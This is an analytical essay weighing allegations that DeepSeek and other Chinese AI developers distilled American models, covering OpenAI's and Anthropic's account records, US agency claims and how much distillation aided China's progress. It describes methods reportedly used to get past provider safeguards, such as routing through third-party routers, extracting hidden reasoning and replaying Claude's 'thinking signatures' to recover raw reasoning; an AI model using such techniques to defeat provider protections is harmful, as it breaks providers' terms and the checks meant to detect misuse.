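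The timing fits the accusation, since answers collected that autumn could have been used in the later stages of training V3 or R1. But "may be linked" is a weak attribution, and the informants did not say how many requests the accounts made or what they asked. This is tentative evidence that DeepSeek collected answers, and it does not directly show that DeepSeek trained on them. Only Microsoft and OpenAI could check the claim, and both stood to lose business to a cheap competitor.

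### The House committee's finding

On 16 April 2025 the House Select Committee on China, a bipartisan committee of the US House of Representatives, published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, an investigation of the company. The report's summary calls it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create its model. This claim covers both collecting model outputs and training on them, and it sounds like the verdict of an independent body.

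However, much of the evidence came from the accusers. Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) notes that the House committee cited testimony from OpenAI. CyberScoop reports that leaders of the American AI industry met the committee and said DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy "dozens" of accounts for American models. In a letter to the committee, an unnamed OpenAI executive also said an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees got around the guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs.

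The executive's claim is more specific than anything OpenAI said in January. If the outputs included o1's hidden reasoning traces, the employees had obtained OpenAI's most useful training material. But the claim rests on OpenAI's own review. The committee had its own interest too, since it exists to scrutinise competition with the Chinese Communist Party and used the investigation to recommend stronger export controls.

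People stated the claim with more certainty as they repeated it. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), dropped the words "highly likely" and presented the unlawful use of training material as something the investigation had revealed. A year later Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, quoted the finding to the same committee in written testimony to support the accusation. He added that the teacher model was OpenAI's and the student model was R1, which the sentence he quoted doesn't specify. The finding rested partly on OpenAI's word, and quoting it added no new evidence.

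### DeepSeek's answer

DeepSeek replied in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper along with the researchers' exchanges with the referees. According to *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a Nature news story reprinted in Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The denial is clear, but it covers only R1, OpenAI and reasoning examples.

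An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* also describes the data behind V3's base version. DeepSeek says it used only plain web pages and e-books for pre-training, with no synthetic data, meaning text that a model generates for use in training. But it noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it says V3 may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding OpenAI's answers during the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training.

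This innocent explanation is plausible. People had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for two years before V3 came out, and anyone who collects trillions of tokens from the web will pick up a lot of them. V3 could therefore sound like ChatGPT, or even call itself ChatGPT, even if nobody at DeepSeek had opened an account, so similar answers are weak evidence. But ChatGPT text on the web doesn't explain why people apparently linked to DeepSeek were taking data from OpenAI's API. It also couldn't have given V3 many of o1's hidden reasoning traces. DeepSeek may have told the truth about the web pages and also collected answers through the API.

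In its paper, DeepSeek says R1's first reasoning examples came from R1-Zero, the experimental model that had learned by trial and error. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems, and DeepSeek kept the readable ones with correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it the same way, and people checked the results. V3 then tidied up the reasoning and the summaries. The paper doesn't name the model that did the earlier rewriting, though it was probably V3 too.

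The test scores suggest that these examples did not give R1 its skill in mathematics. R1-Zero, which did not train on them, scored almost as well as the final R1. The first version of R1 that trained on them scored much lower, and its scores recovered only after later training. So if DeepSeek had secretly used traces from o1 at this stage, they would have improved R1's readability much more than its mathematics. This argument assumes that DeepSeek described R1-Zero honestly. It also does not establish what the base model had already learned, because DeepSeek says the mathematics and code in V3's pre-training text contained a significant amount of reasoning.

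DeepSeek also trained R1 on examples from V3's fine-tuning data for tasks such as writing and answering general questions. The V3 technical report attributes those examples to DeepSeek's own models and human annotators, but DeepSeek's denial to Nature's referees concerned only reasoning. If DeepSeek did train the original models on OpenAI's answers, those answers are more likely to be in this data than in R1's mathematics data.

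The referees could judge DeepSeek's method better than its training data, which the company did not publish. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the R1 paper, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve its algorithms. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero for what it discloses about its web crawling, and notes that when someone asked on GitHub for the name of its crawler, nobody answered. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by an author of a published critique of the R1 paper, calls for mandatory documentation of training data and independent audits.

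Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the denial was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". That is limited praise, because developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to check such a claim. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not completely rule out that R1 was trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other groups' attempts to reproduce the work showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without them.

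Tunstall's argument is stronger evidence than DeepSeek's own account, because it relies on people who gain nothing from clearing the company. It suggests that distillation did not help DeepSeek much, at least for reasoning. But it does not settle whether DeepSeek distilled American models, since a developer may copy something it could have produced itself if copying is quicker.

### Accounts traced to employees

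OpenAI repeated its accusation in a memo to the House committee on 12 February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, report that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers. According to Bloomberg's account in the Taipei Times, an internal OpenAI review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had gone through third-party routers, which pass requests on to a model and so hide who sent them. OpenAI said that employees had also written code to obtain answers from American models in "programmatic ways", and that the answers were for training the next generation of R1.

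APIs are designed for programmatic access, so that detail alone proves little. It becomes suspicious if the people behind it were hiding their employer from a company whose terms bar competitors from training on its answers. OpenAI was now linking accounts to DeepSeek employees, whereas Microsoft had spoken of people who might be connected to DeepSeek. This strengthens the evidence that DeepSeek collected OpenAI's answers, but the claim that it trained on them was OpenAI's inference about what happened after it sent them.

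FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, says that OpenAI released the memo publicly. The account records behind the allegation were not public. As the Taipei Times points out, DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers charge no monthly subscription, which threatens American companies that have spent billions and charge for their best services. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, said the same day that Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*.

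Eleven days later Anthropic published the first count, attributing to DeepSeek more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer. The accounts had sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and shared payment methods, which suggested to Anthropic that someone was spreading the work across them to go faster and avoid detection. Anthropic traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek using request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request. It did not name the researchers or publish the metadata. It also said that other companies had confirmed some of its attributions, but did not say whether the one to DeepSeek was among them.

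These details make collection hard to dismiss unless Anthropic invented or badly misread its records. The requests for reconstructed reasoning and grades are also evidence of training, because a developer can train on both. Grading also has an innocent use, since developers often test one model by having another judge its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* reports tests that used OpenAI's models as judges. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for wanting thousands of reconstructed reasoning traces.

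The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic found could have improved particular skills considerably, but they couldn't account for a whole frontier model. The Shanghai group that imitated o1 got good results from tens of thousands of reasoning traces. But DeepSeek had V3 make at least 264,000 judgements (four for each of 66,000 pairs of answers) for R1's helpfulness grader alone, and it trained its small student models on 800,000 samples. Even if every exchange had been a reasoning trace, the total would have been less than a fifth of those samples. Anthropic didn't say when the exchanges took place or which of DeepSeek's models they were for.

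Anthropic had a political interest as well as a commercial one. It supports controls on chip exports, and in the same post it complained that people take China's rapid progress as proof that the controls don't work. It said this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. If DeepSeek had succeeded on its own, the controls would be harder to defend. Anthropic's interest doesn't suggest that the account records are false, but readers have reason to be careful with its larger claim about China's progress, which 150,000 exchanges can't support in DeepSeek's case.

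### The security agencies and their dates

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, repeated the accusation in an advisory to American companies, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The NSA intercepts foreign communications, CISA helps protect American computer networks, and the FBI investigates espionage. The agencies write that DeepSeek has run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to produce training data for its models, including R1. They also accuse five other Chinese developers and say the Chinese government probably knew.

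The agencies state as fact that DeepSeek collected American models' answers and trained on them. They also list twelve models from which DeepSeek allegedly took training data for "their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list doesn't fit those dates. The last column of the table gives the first DeepSeek release that could have been trained on each model's answers, assuming that collection and training take at least a few weeks.

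| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | First DeepSeek release that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
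| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has not sold any models under those names, so the agencies probably mean the small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which came out in July 2024 and April 2025 respectively.

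The original V3 and R1 could therefore have learned from only two of the twelve models, or three if "GPT-4 Mini" is GPT-4o mini. But DeepSeek kept both names for later versions, and the later versions explain most of the list. The R1 of May 2025 could have trained on answers from Gemini 2.5, and the V3.2 of December 2025 on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the agencies meant V3 and R1 as whole families of models, the pairings are possible.

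The later versions don't fit the period well either. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025, which is late for "mid-2025", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, which is too late. DeepSeek might have had access to a model before its public release, but the agencies don't claim that. The most likely explanation is a drafting mistake. The agencies may have combined lists that ran to the end of 2025 and put the wrong end date above them. Such a mistake would suggest that nobody checked the list against the release dates before three agencies signed it, but it wouldn't make the accusation false.

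The confusion affects the agencies' claim about cost. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of the data acquired through distillation. But that figure is for the V3 of December 2024, and at least nine of the twelve listed models didn't exist then, so they couldn't have contributed to it. Answers from GPT-4 or GPT-4o may have contributed, as OpenAI suspected.

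The agencies make the strongest claim about how much distillation helped, calling it the "critical core" of these companies' development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies wanted the answers, but measuring how much the answers helped would require comparing models trained with and without them. The agencies also report millions of exchanges for all six companies together, with no separate count for DeepSeek. They say the skills DeepSeek took include legal work, creative writing, coaching and tool use. They don't list mathematics, the field in which R1 made its name, for DeepSeek, though they do for Moonshot, another of the accused companies.

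The agencies could have evidence that the companies can't get, because the NSA may have intercepted messages inside DeepSeek and the FBI can question witnesses. If the advisory were based on such evidence, it would be the first from anyone other than a competitor of DeepSeek or a competitor's partner. But in the passage on DeepSeek, the agencies don't say whether they investigated for themselves or relied on what the companies told them, and the only footnote is to DeepSeek's own technical report. So it is hard to give the advisory much more weight than the companies' accounts.

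### Claude behind DeepSeek's own service

The most detailed allegation, and the strangest, is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse of Claude. It attributes more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July 2026. That is an average of about 864,000 a day, nearly six times the entire total that Anthropic had reported in February.

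Many of these exchanges may have had nothing to do with training. Some programmers use DeepSeek's models through third-party coding tools, such as OpenCode or Anthropic's Claude Code, which let a model edit files and run commands. Anthropic says DeepSeek checked incoming requests for text that identified these tools and tagged the users. It says DeepSeek then forwarded selected users' requests to Claude Opus and passed off Claude's answers as its own model's.

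Forwarding a request deceives the customer and breaks Anthropic's rules, but it is distillation only if DeepSeek trains on the exchange. DeepSeek would have had good reason to do that, because real requests from working programmers, with answers from a stronger model, are excellent training material. Anthropic says elsewhere in the report that DeepSeek did use the answers as training data. But it doesn't name any DeepSeek model trained on them, although it names three versions of Qwen in its case against Alibaba. It also doesn't say how many of the 12.1 million exchanges were forwarded requests, so that figure is only an upper limit on the training data DeepSeek gained in those two weeks.

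Another part of the operation, the extraction of Claude's raw reasoning, is better evidence of training. Claude gives customers a "thinking signature" in place of that reasoning, a reference that lets Anthropic's system look it up if the conversation continues. Anthropic says DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. These were the real reasoning traces, unlike the reconstructions Anthropic described in February. A programmer who wants working code has no use for them, and it is hard to see why DeepSeek would build a system to extract them except to train a model.

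Attribution is difficult because the developers shared suppliers. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account or internet address alone isn't enough to identify a developer. A dishonest reseller could also sell access to DeepSeek but supply Claude instead, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it ruled this out. Anthropic expresses high confidence in its attributions, and it would be odd for a reseller to set up the tagging it describes, but readers can't verify the details.

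People outside the two companies could at least check this allegation. DeepSeek's customers have their own copies of what they sent and received that July, and they could compare them with Anthropic's records. But the three customers Anthropic gives as examples seem unlikely to volunteer their copies: an employee of a Chinese technology company, an IT operator handling data from a Russian defence agency, and engineers building a surveillance system for a Chinese police force.

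The July traffic came eighteen months after R1, so it can't show how DeepSeek built the models that OpenAI first complained about. But if Anthropic is right, DeepSeek was willing to break a provider's rules on a large scale, which makes the earlier suspicions somewhat easier to believe. DeepSeek's denial to the Nature referees doesn't answer Anthropic's accusations, because it came before them and concerned OpenAI's models. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the report gives no figures.

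### Records that would settle the matter

The providers already have the records that would prove their models' outputs were collected. A court or an independent auditor could examine the account names, payments, internet addresses and requests in confidence and decide whether they connect the collection to DeepSeek. Protecting other customers' data is therefore no reason to withhold the evidence from everyone.

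To prove that DeepSeek trained on the providers' answers, the examiner would also need the data that DeepSeek used after pre-training, including the examples used to train V3. The providers could supply the answers they had sent to the suspicious accounts, and a program could search DeepSeek's data for the same passages. Two models rarely produce the same hundred words of free prose by chance. A passage might have reached DeepSeek through the open web, but that becomes unlikely if thousands of matches come from answers that went only to those accounts. DeepSeek could clear itself if it let someone trustworthy run the search and they found nothing.

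A weaker test doesn't need DeepSeek's help, because the parameters of V3 and R1 are public. Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that exact wording. OpenAI could measure the probability V3 assigns to the answers sent to the suspicious accounts, and compare it with the probability for similar answers sent to other customers in the same weeks. ChatGPT text that V3 learned from web pages should affect both sets about equally, so a clearly higher probability for the first set would suggest that V3 was trained on the answers sent to those accounts. Finding no difference would prove little, since DeepSeek may have rewritten the answers or used them only for grading.

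Only an experiment could measure how much DeepSeek's models gained from the disputed answers. DeepSeek, or an auditor with its data and enough chips, would repeat the later training without those answers and compare the results. This would be fairly cheap. DeepSeek put V3's post-training at 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000 at the rental price it assumed, and Scientific American puts the cost of turning the base model into R1 at $294,000. To find out how much V3 gained from ChatGPT text on the web, someone would have to remove that text and repeat the pre-training, which would cost more than $5 million, and they could never be sure they had found it all.

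## How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Such an experiment would cost far more for the models of 2026 than for V3. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank that regards the practice as a serious threat, puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody has published an experiment of this kind, so estimates of how much distillation contributes rest on indirect evidence.

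Chinese developers stay close to the frontier with much less computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Yet Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

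### From 150,000 exchanges to 151 million

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were the smallest count in Anthropic's accusation of February 2026. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Both companies mainly wanted agentic skills, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

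Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. By September the count was over 151 million for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Anthropic says Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude Opus 4.6 or 4.7 write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly turned the texts into fine-tuning data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

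Of the three Qwen generations, only Qwen 3.7 could have gained from the 151 million exchanges, which took place from May to July, unless Alibaba updated the earlier models after release. Epoch AI lists the first Qwen 3.5 models in February, eleven days after Opus 4.6 came out, and the Qwen 3.6 models in March and April. Anthropic may also know of earlier traffic that it didn't count.

The September report also attributes 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, which allegedly passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's, much as DeepSeek did with its own customers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts. The report attributes 3.4 million exchanges over 17 days to Z.ai and 400,000 over 20 days to Xiaomi. It gives no counts for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with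 Claude from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly set up a shell company that resold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training.

Google has reported similar activity against its Gemini models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. But CNAS notes that Google did not identify who was behind it.

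Nearly all the large numbers therefore come from Anthropic. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by another American think tank, cautions that they are a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the US agencies' accusations had no factual or legal basis, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

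### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with nearly three trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It immediately ranked above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building web pages and other user interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The ranking came from Arena, where users vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them.

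Within days Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation and of using banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand. Hours later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation.

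In September the three US agencies made a more specific claim in their advisory, summarised by Caixin Global, that Moonshot took "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. This is doubtful, because Fable 5 came out in June, only weeks before K3. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open American model Olmo 3, concludes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came too late to contribute anything to K3's training. Anthropic's September report doesn't support the agencies' claim either. Only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a model of the more powerful Mythos class, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. The requests that Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus. The agencies' claim would need other evidence, which they may have had.

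On 30 September OpenAI also accused people associated with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in July to try to extract hidden reasoning. OpenAI did not say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, and it described the attempts as "not necessarily successful". The requests started at a low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, over a week after K3's release. If Moonshot was behind them, it was probably collecting material for a later model.

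That leaves Opus as the American teacher model most likely to have helped K3. Moonshot had allegedly been collecting Claude's answers since before February, early enough to use them in training K3. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how many it used, or what K3 would have been like without them.

### What Chinese documents describe

Some evidence comes from more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents that Reuters reviewed for a November 2026 article. The Straits Times published it as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The findings include the Shanghai imitation of o1 and work by large companies. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training small Qwen models on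 it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for several AI agents working together on a programming problem. A smaller model learned from these plans how to divide up the work.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a Chinese team can make one expensive query to get an American model's solution to a hard problem, then train on it as often as it likes. Chinese companies have also written software to automate the process. The government encourages distillation to bring cheap AI into factories, but there is no instruction in its documents to distil American models.

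The review shows that training on answers from American models has spread well beyond the companies Anthropic has accused, and that researchers have written about it quite openly. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because its examples are small models and GPT-4o was an old model to learn from by 2026. A company could use American models' answers for a narrow task such as translation and still have built its best model in some other way.

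### How far counting tokens gets

If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges has 5,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI assumes for R1's training samples, they total 0.75 billion tokens. That is about 0.005% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pre-train V3. But the models distilled from R1 used only 800,000 samples, or 4 billion tokens on the same assumption, and the exchanges equal 19% of that.

The next table applies the assumption to all of Anthropic's counts.

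| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Tokens at 5,000 each | Multiple of the R1 students' 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.75 billion | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | Reported February 2026 | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 4 |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | 13 million | 65 billion | 16 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | 400,000 | 2 billion | 0.5 |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | 151 million | 755 billion | 189 |
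| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | 23 million | 115 billion | 29 |
| Z.ai | 17 days, June–July 2026 | 3.4 million | 17 billion | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | 12.1 million | 61 billion | 15 |

The token total depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together in February. He thinks this could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens and a set ten times larger would be very reasonable. At Lambert's lengths, Alibaba's exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, a tenth to a quarter of V3's pre-training text.

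Even so, the volume of the exchanges is a poor measure of how much they helped. Post-training needs far less text than pre-training, so comparing the exchanges with pre-training text may understate their importance. Post-training took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek's V3.

Comparing the exchanges with the R1 students' data has the opposite fault, because an exchange isn't the same as a training example. When an AI agent writes software, it usually sends the whole conversation again with every new step, so a task with 50 steps counts as 50 exchanges and most of their text is repeated. Anthropic says most of Z.ai's exchanges over ten days in June went into cleaning up reasoning that Z.ai had already extracted. Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure, which may have been valuable but isn't distillation.

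Making good training data is also hard, even with a good teacher model. Interconnects notes that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's answers, for reasons they couldn't predict. In the August piece, Lambert adds that the open projects he follows have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected one often works best.

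The counts could also be too low. They leave out undetected campaigns, transcripts that a developer bought from resellers, and answers that reached it through another Chinese model. CNAS stresses this last route because once one developer has distilled an American model and published the resulting model's parameters, all the others can distil from that model.

### What DeepSeek worked out for itself

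DeepSeek's own engineering explains why V3 was cheap to train. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token of text, so V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training, which works out to about 340 trillion calculations per second on each chip. That is well within what an H800 can do, so the reported figure is consistent with the model's size. Text from ChatGPT may have made V3 better for the money, but it couldn't have reduced the number of calculations.

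Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ calculations in total and guesses, with much less confidence, that o1 took ten times as many. It singles out two of DeepSeek's inventions, multi-head latent attention and GRPO, as signs of excellent research judgement.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory. While a language model writes, it stores a set of numbers for each earlier token so it can refer back to that token, and in a long text these numbers fill up the chip's memory. A standard design with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores a compressed version with 576 and reconstructs what it needs. This makes long reasoning traces much more efficient to produce, which helps in serving customers and in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write enormous numbers of them.

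DeepSeek trained R1 with a group-based reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The usual method trained a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer would do. DeepSeek replaced that network with the average score of a group of answers. It published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI showed o1, so the method can't be an imitation of o1.

Nobody could learn such things from another model's answers to mathematics problems. They also helped DeepSeek's Chinese competitors. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, aiproem passes on an explanation from people in the field that DeepSeek openly releases a base model near the frontier, and the other companies do their own post-training to close the remaining gap. If that is right, some of what these companies appear to have copied from America came from DeepSeek.

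But DeepSeek's published inventions can't fully explain why the gap stays small, because American companies read the papers too. If both sides adopt an improvement, the side with ten times the computing power keeps its advantage. Epoch AI doubts that companies with little computing power innovate faster than companies with more, which pay more for researchers and can run more experiments. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps whoever is behind, which is probably the best argument for crediting it with a large share of China's progress.

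### The main reason, or one of several?

A US official familiar with talks between the two governments in July told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The joint advisory calls it the core of the companies' strategy. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three of Reuters' sources were anonymous, and each gave the answer that suited their side.

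Epoch AI, in the most careful independent estimate, guesses that distillation lets a developer get very close to the frontier's broad capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Epoch AI admits that the evidence is thin. Models distilled from R1 matched models trained with much more computing power, but the saving varied from several-fold on a science test to over a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they were distilled from and only slightly worse on many tests.

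A saving in computing power can be converted into time. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. A developer that also cuts it to a third through distillation has saved about a year of progress. Without distillation, its four-month lag would grow to sixteen months. On those numbers, the American official would be right.

This assumes, however, that a developer cut off from American models has no substitute for their answers. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that it has several. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that distils from other models because this is cheaper and less trouble than hiring people. American developers pay experts in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Chinese companies could do the same, since China has plenty of such experts. A developer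 can also sample many answers from its own model, fine-tune it on the correct ones and repeat. This takes more computing power than distillation, but R1-Zero learned to reason this way without examples from another model.

Beren and Lambert both think distillation is becoming less important. It mainly gives a model a good start before reinforcement learning, which now accounts for more of the final performance. In reinforcement learning a model has to learn from its own attempts, so answers from Claude can't replace them, and producing them takes most of the computing power. A teacher model could still grade the attempts, but Lambert considers such grading messy and a model like Fable 5 far too expensive for it. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a new field. His example is a test of research-level physics. American models are far ahead on it, and a few good solutions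 would let a Chinese model start making progress.

CNAS responds that a model that starts reinforcement learning with better skills solves more of the problems, so it can learn from harder ones and finish further ahead. If so, a good start is worth more than its share of the training suggests. How much more is still unknown, and this is probably the main question dividing the two camps. DeepSeek's results give each side some support, since R1-Zero did well in mathematics without a good start, while the small models gained a lot from one.

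CNAS also argues that running such campaigns would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they brought nothing. That is true, but the benefit could still be small, because the campaigns cost little compared with training a model, especially for operators who use stolen payment cards. Saving a few weeks or the fees of some human experts would be enough to justify them. CNAS adds that China has few companies selling expert data of the kind American developers buy. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that more will appear as soon as there is demand, since the business is easy to enter. It also predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback, and worse for independent companies than for the large technology groups, which have their own data. Alibaba, which allegedly ran by far the largest campaign, is one of those groups and so may be among the companies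 that need distillation least.

Changes in the gap between American and Chinese models don't closely match the alleged distillation either. According to approximate figures in SCSP's report, the best Chinese model was 26 points behind on Epoch AI's index in September 2023, about 3 points behind when R1 came out in January 2025, and 9 points behind by November 2025. In a later comparison, K3 trails Fable 5 by 5 points. The gap was narrowest before any of the campaigns of millions of exchanges that Anthropic has described, and it widened during a year in which several companies were allegedly collecting answers in bulk. Undetected collection or a shortage of chips could account for this, and SCSP says convergence doesn't establish causation. But if distillation were the main force behind China's progress, one would expect a closer match.

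Companies can also follow a leader without using its model's answers. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came fairly close to its performance within seven months, before DeepMind had published the details. Epoch AI has also heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced o1's kind of reasoning within about two weeks of its announcement. Much of the help a follower gets comes from knowing that something works, and Chinese companies would still know that if every API were closed to them.

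The evidence therefore doesn't support calling distillation "the main reason" for China's progress, particularly for R1. It seems more likely that training on answers from American models saves companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax some months of work on agentic tasks, where Claude has been an unusually good teacher model, and much less in mathematics, where many models can serve as teachers.

### Benchmarks and real use

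If distilled models did well on tests but badly in use, the four-month lag would understate how far behind Chinese developers are. The White House took this view in a memorandum of 23 April 2026, writing that such models don't reproduce the full performance of the original but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" (quoted in Lebovic 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*).

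Some evidence supports this. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, measures how long open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already achieved. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The analysis may slightly overstate the private lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret run the open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve them badly. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have seen, and put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about 8 months behind.

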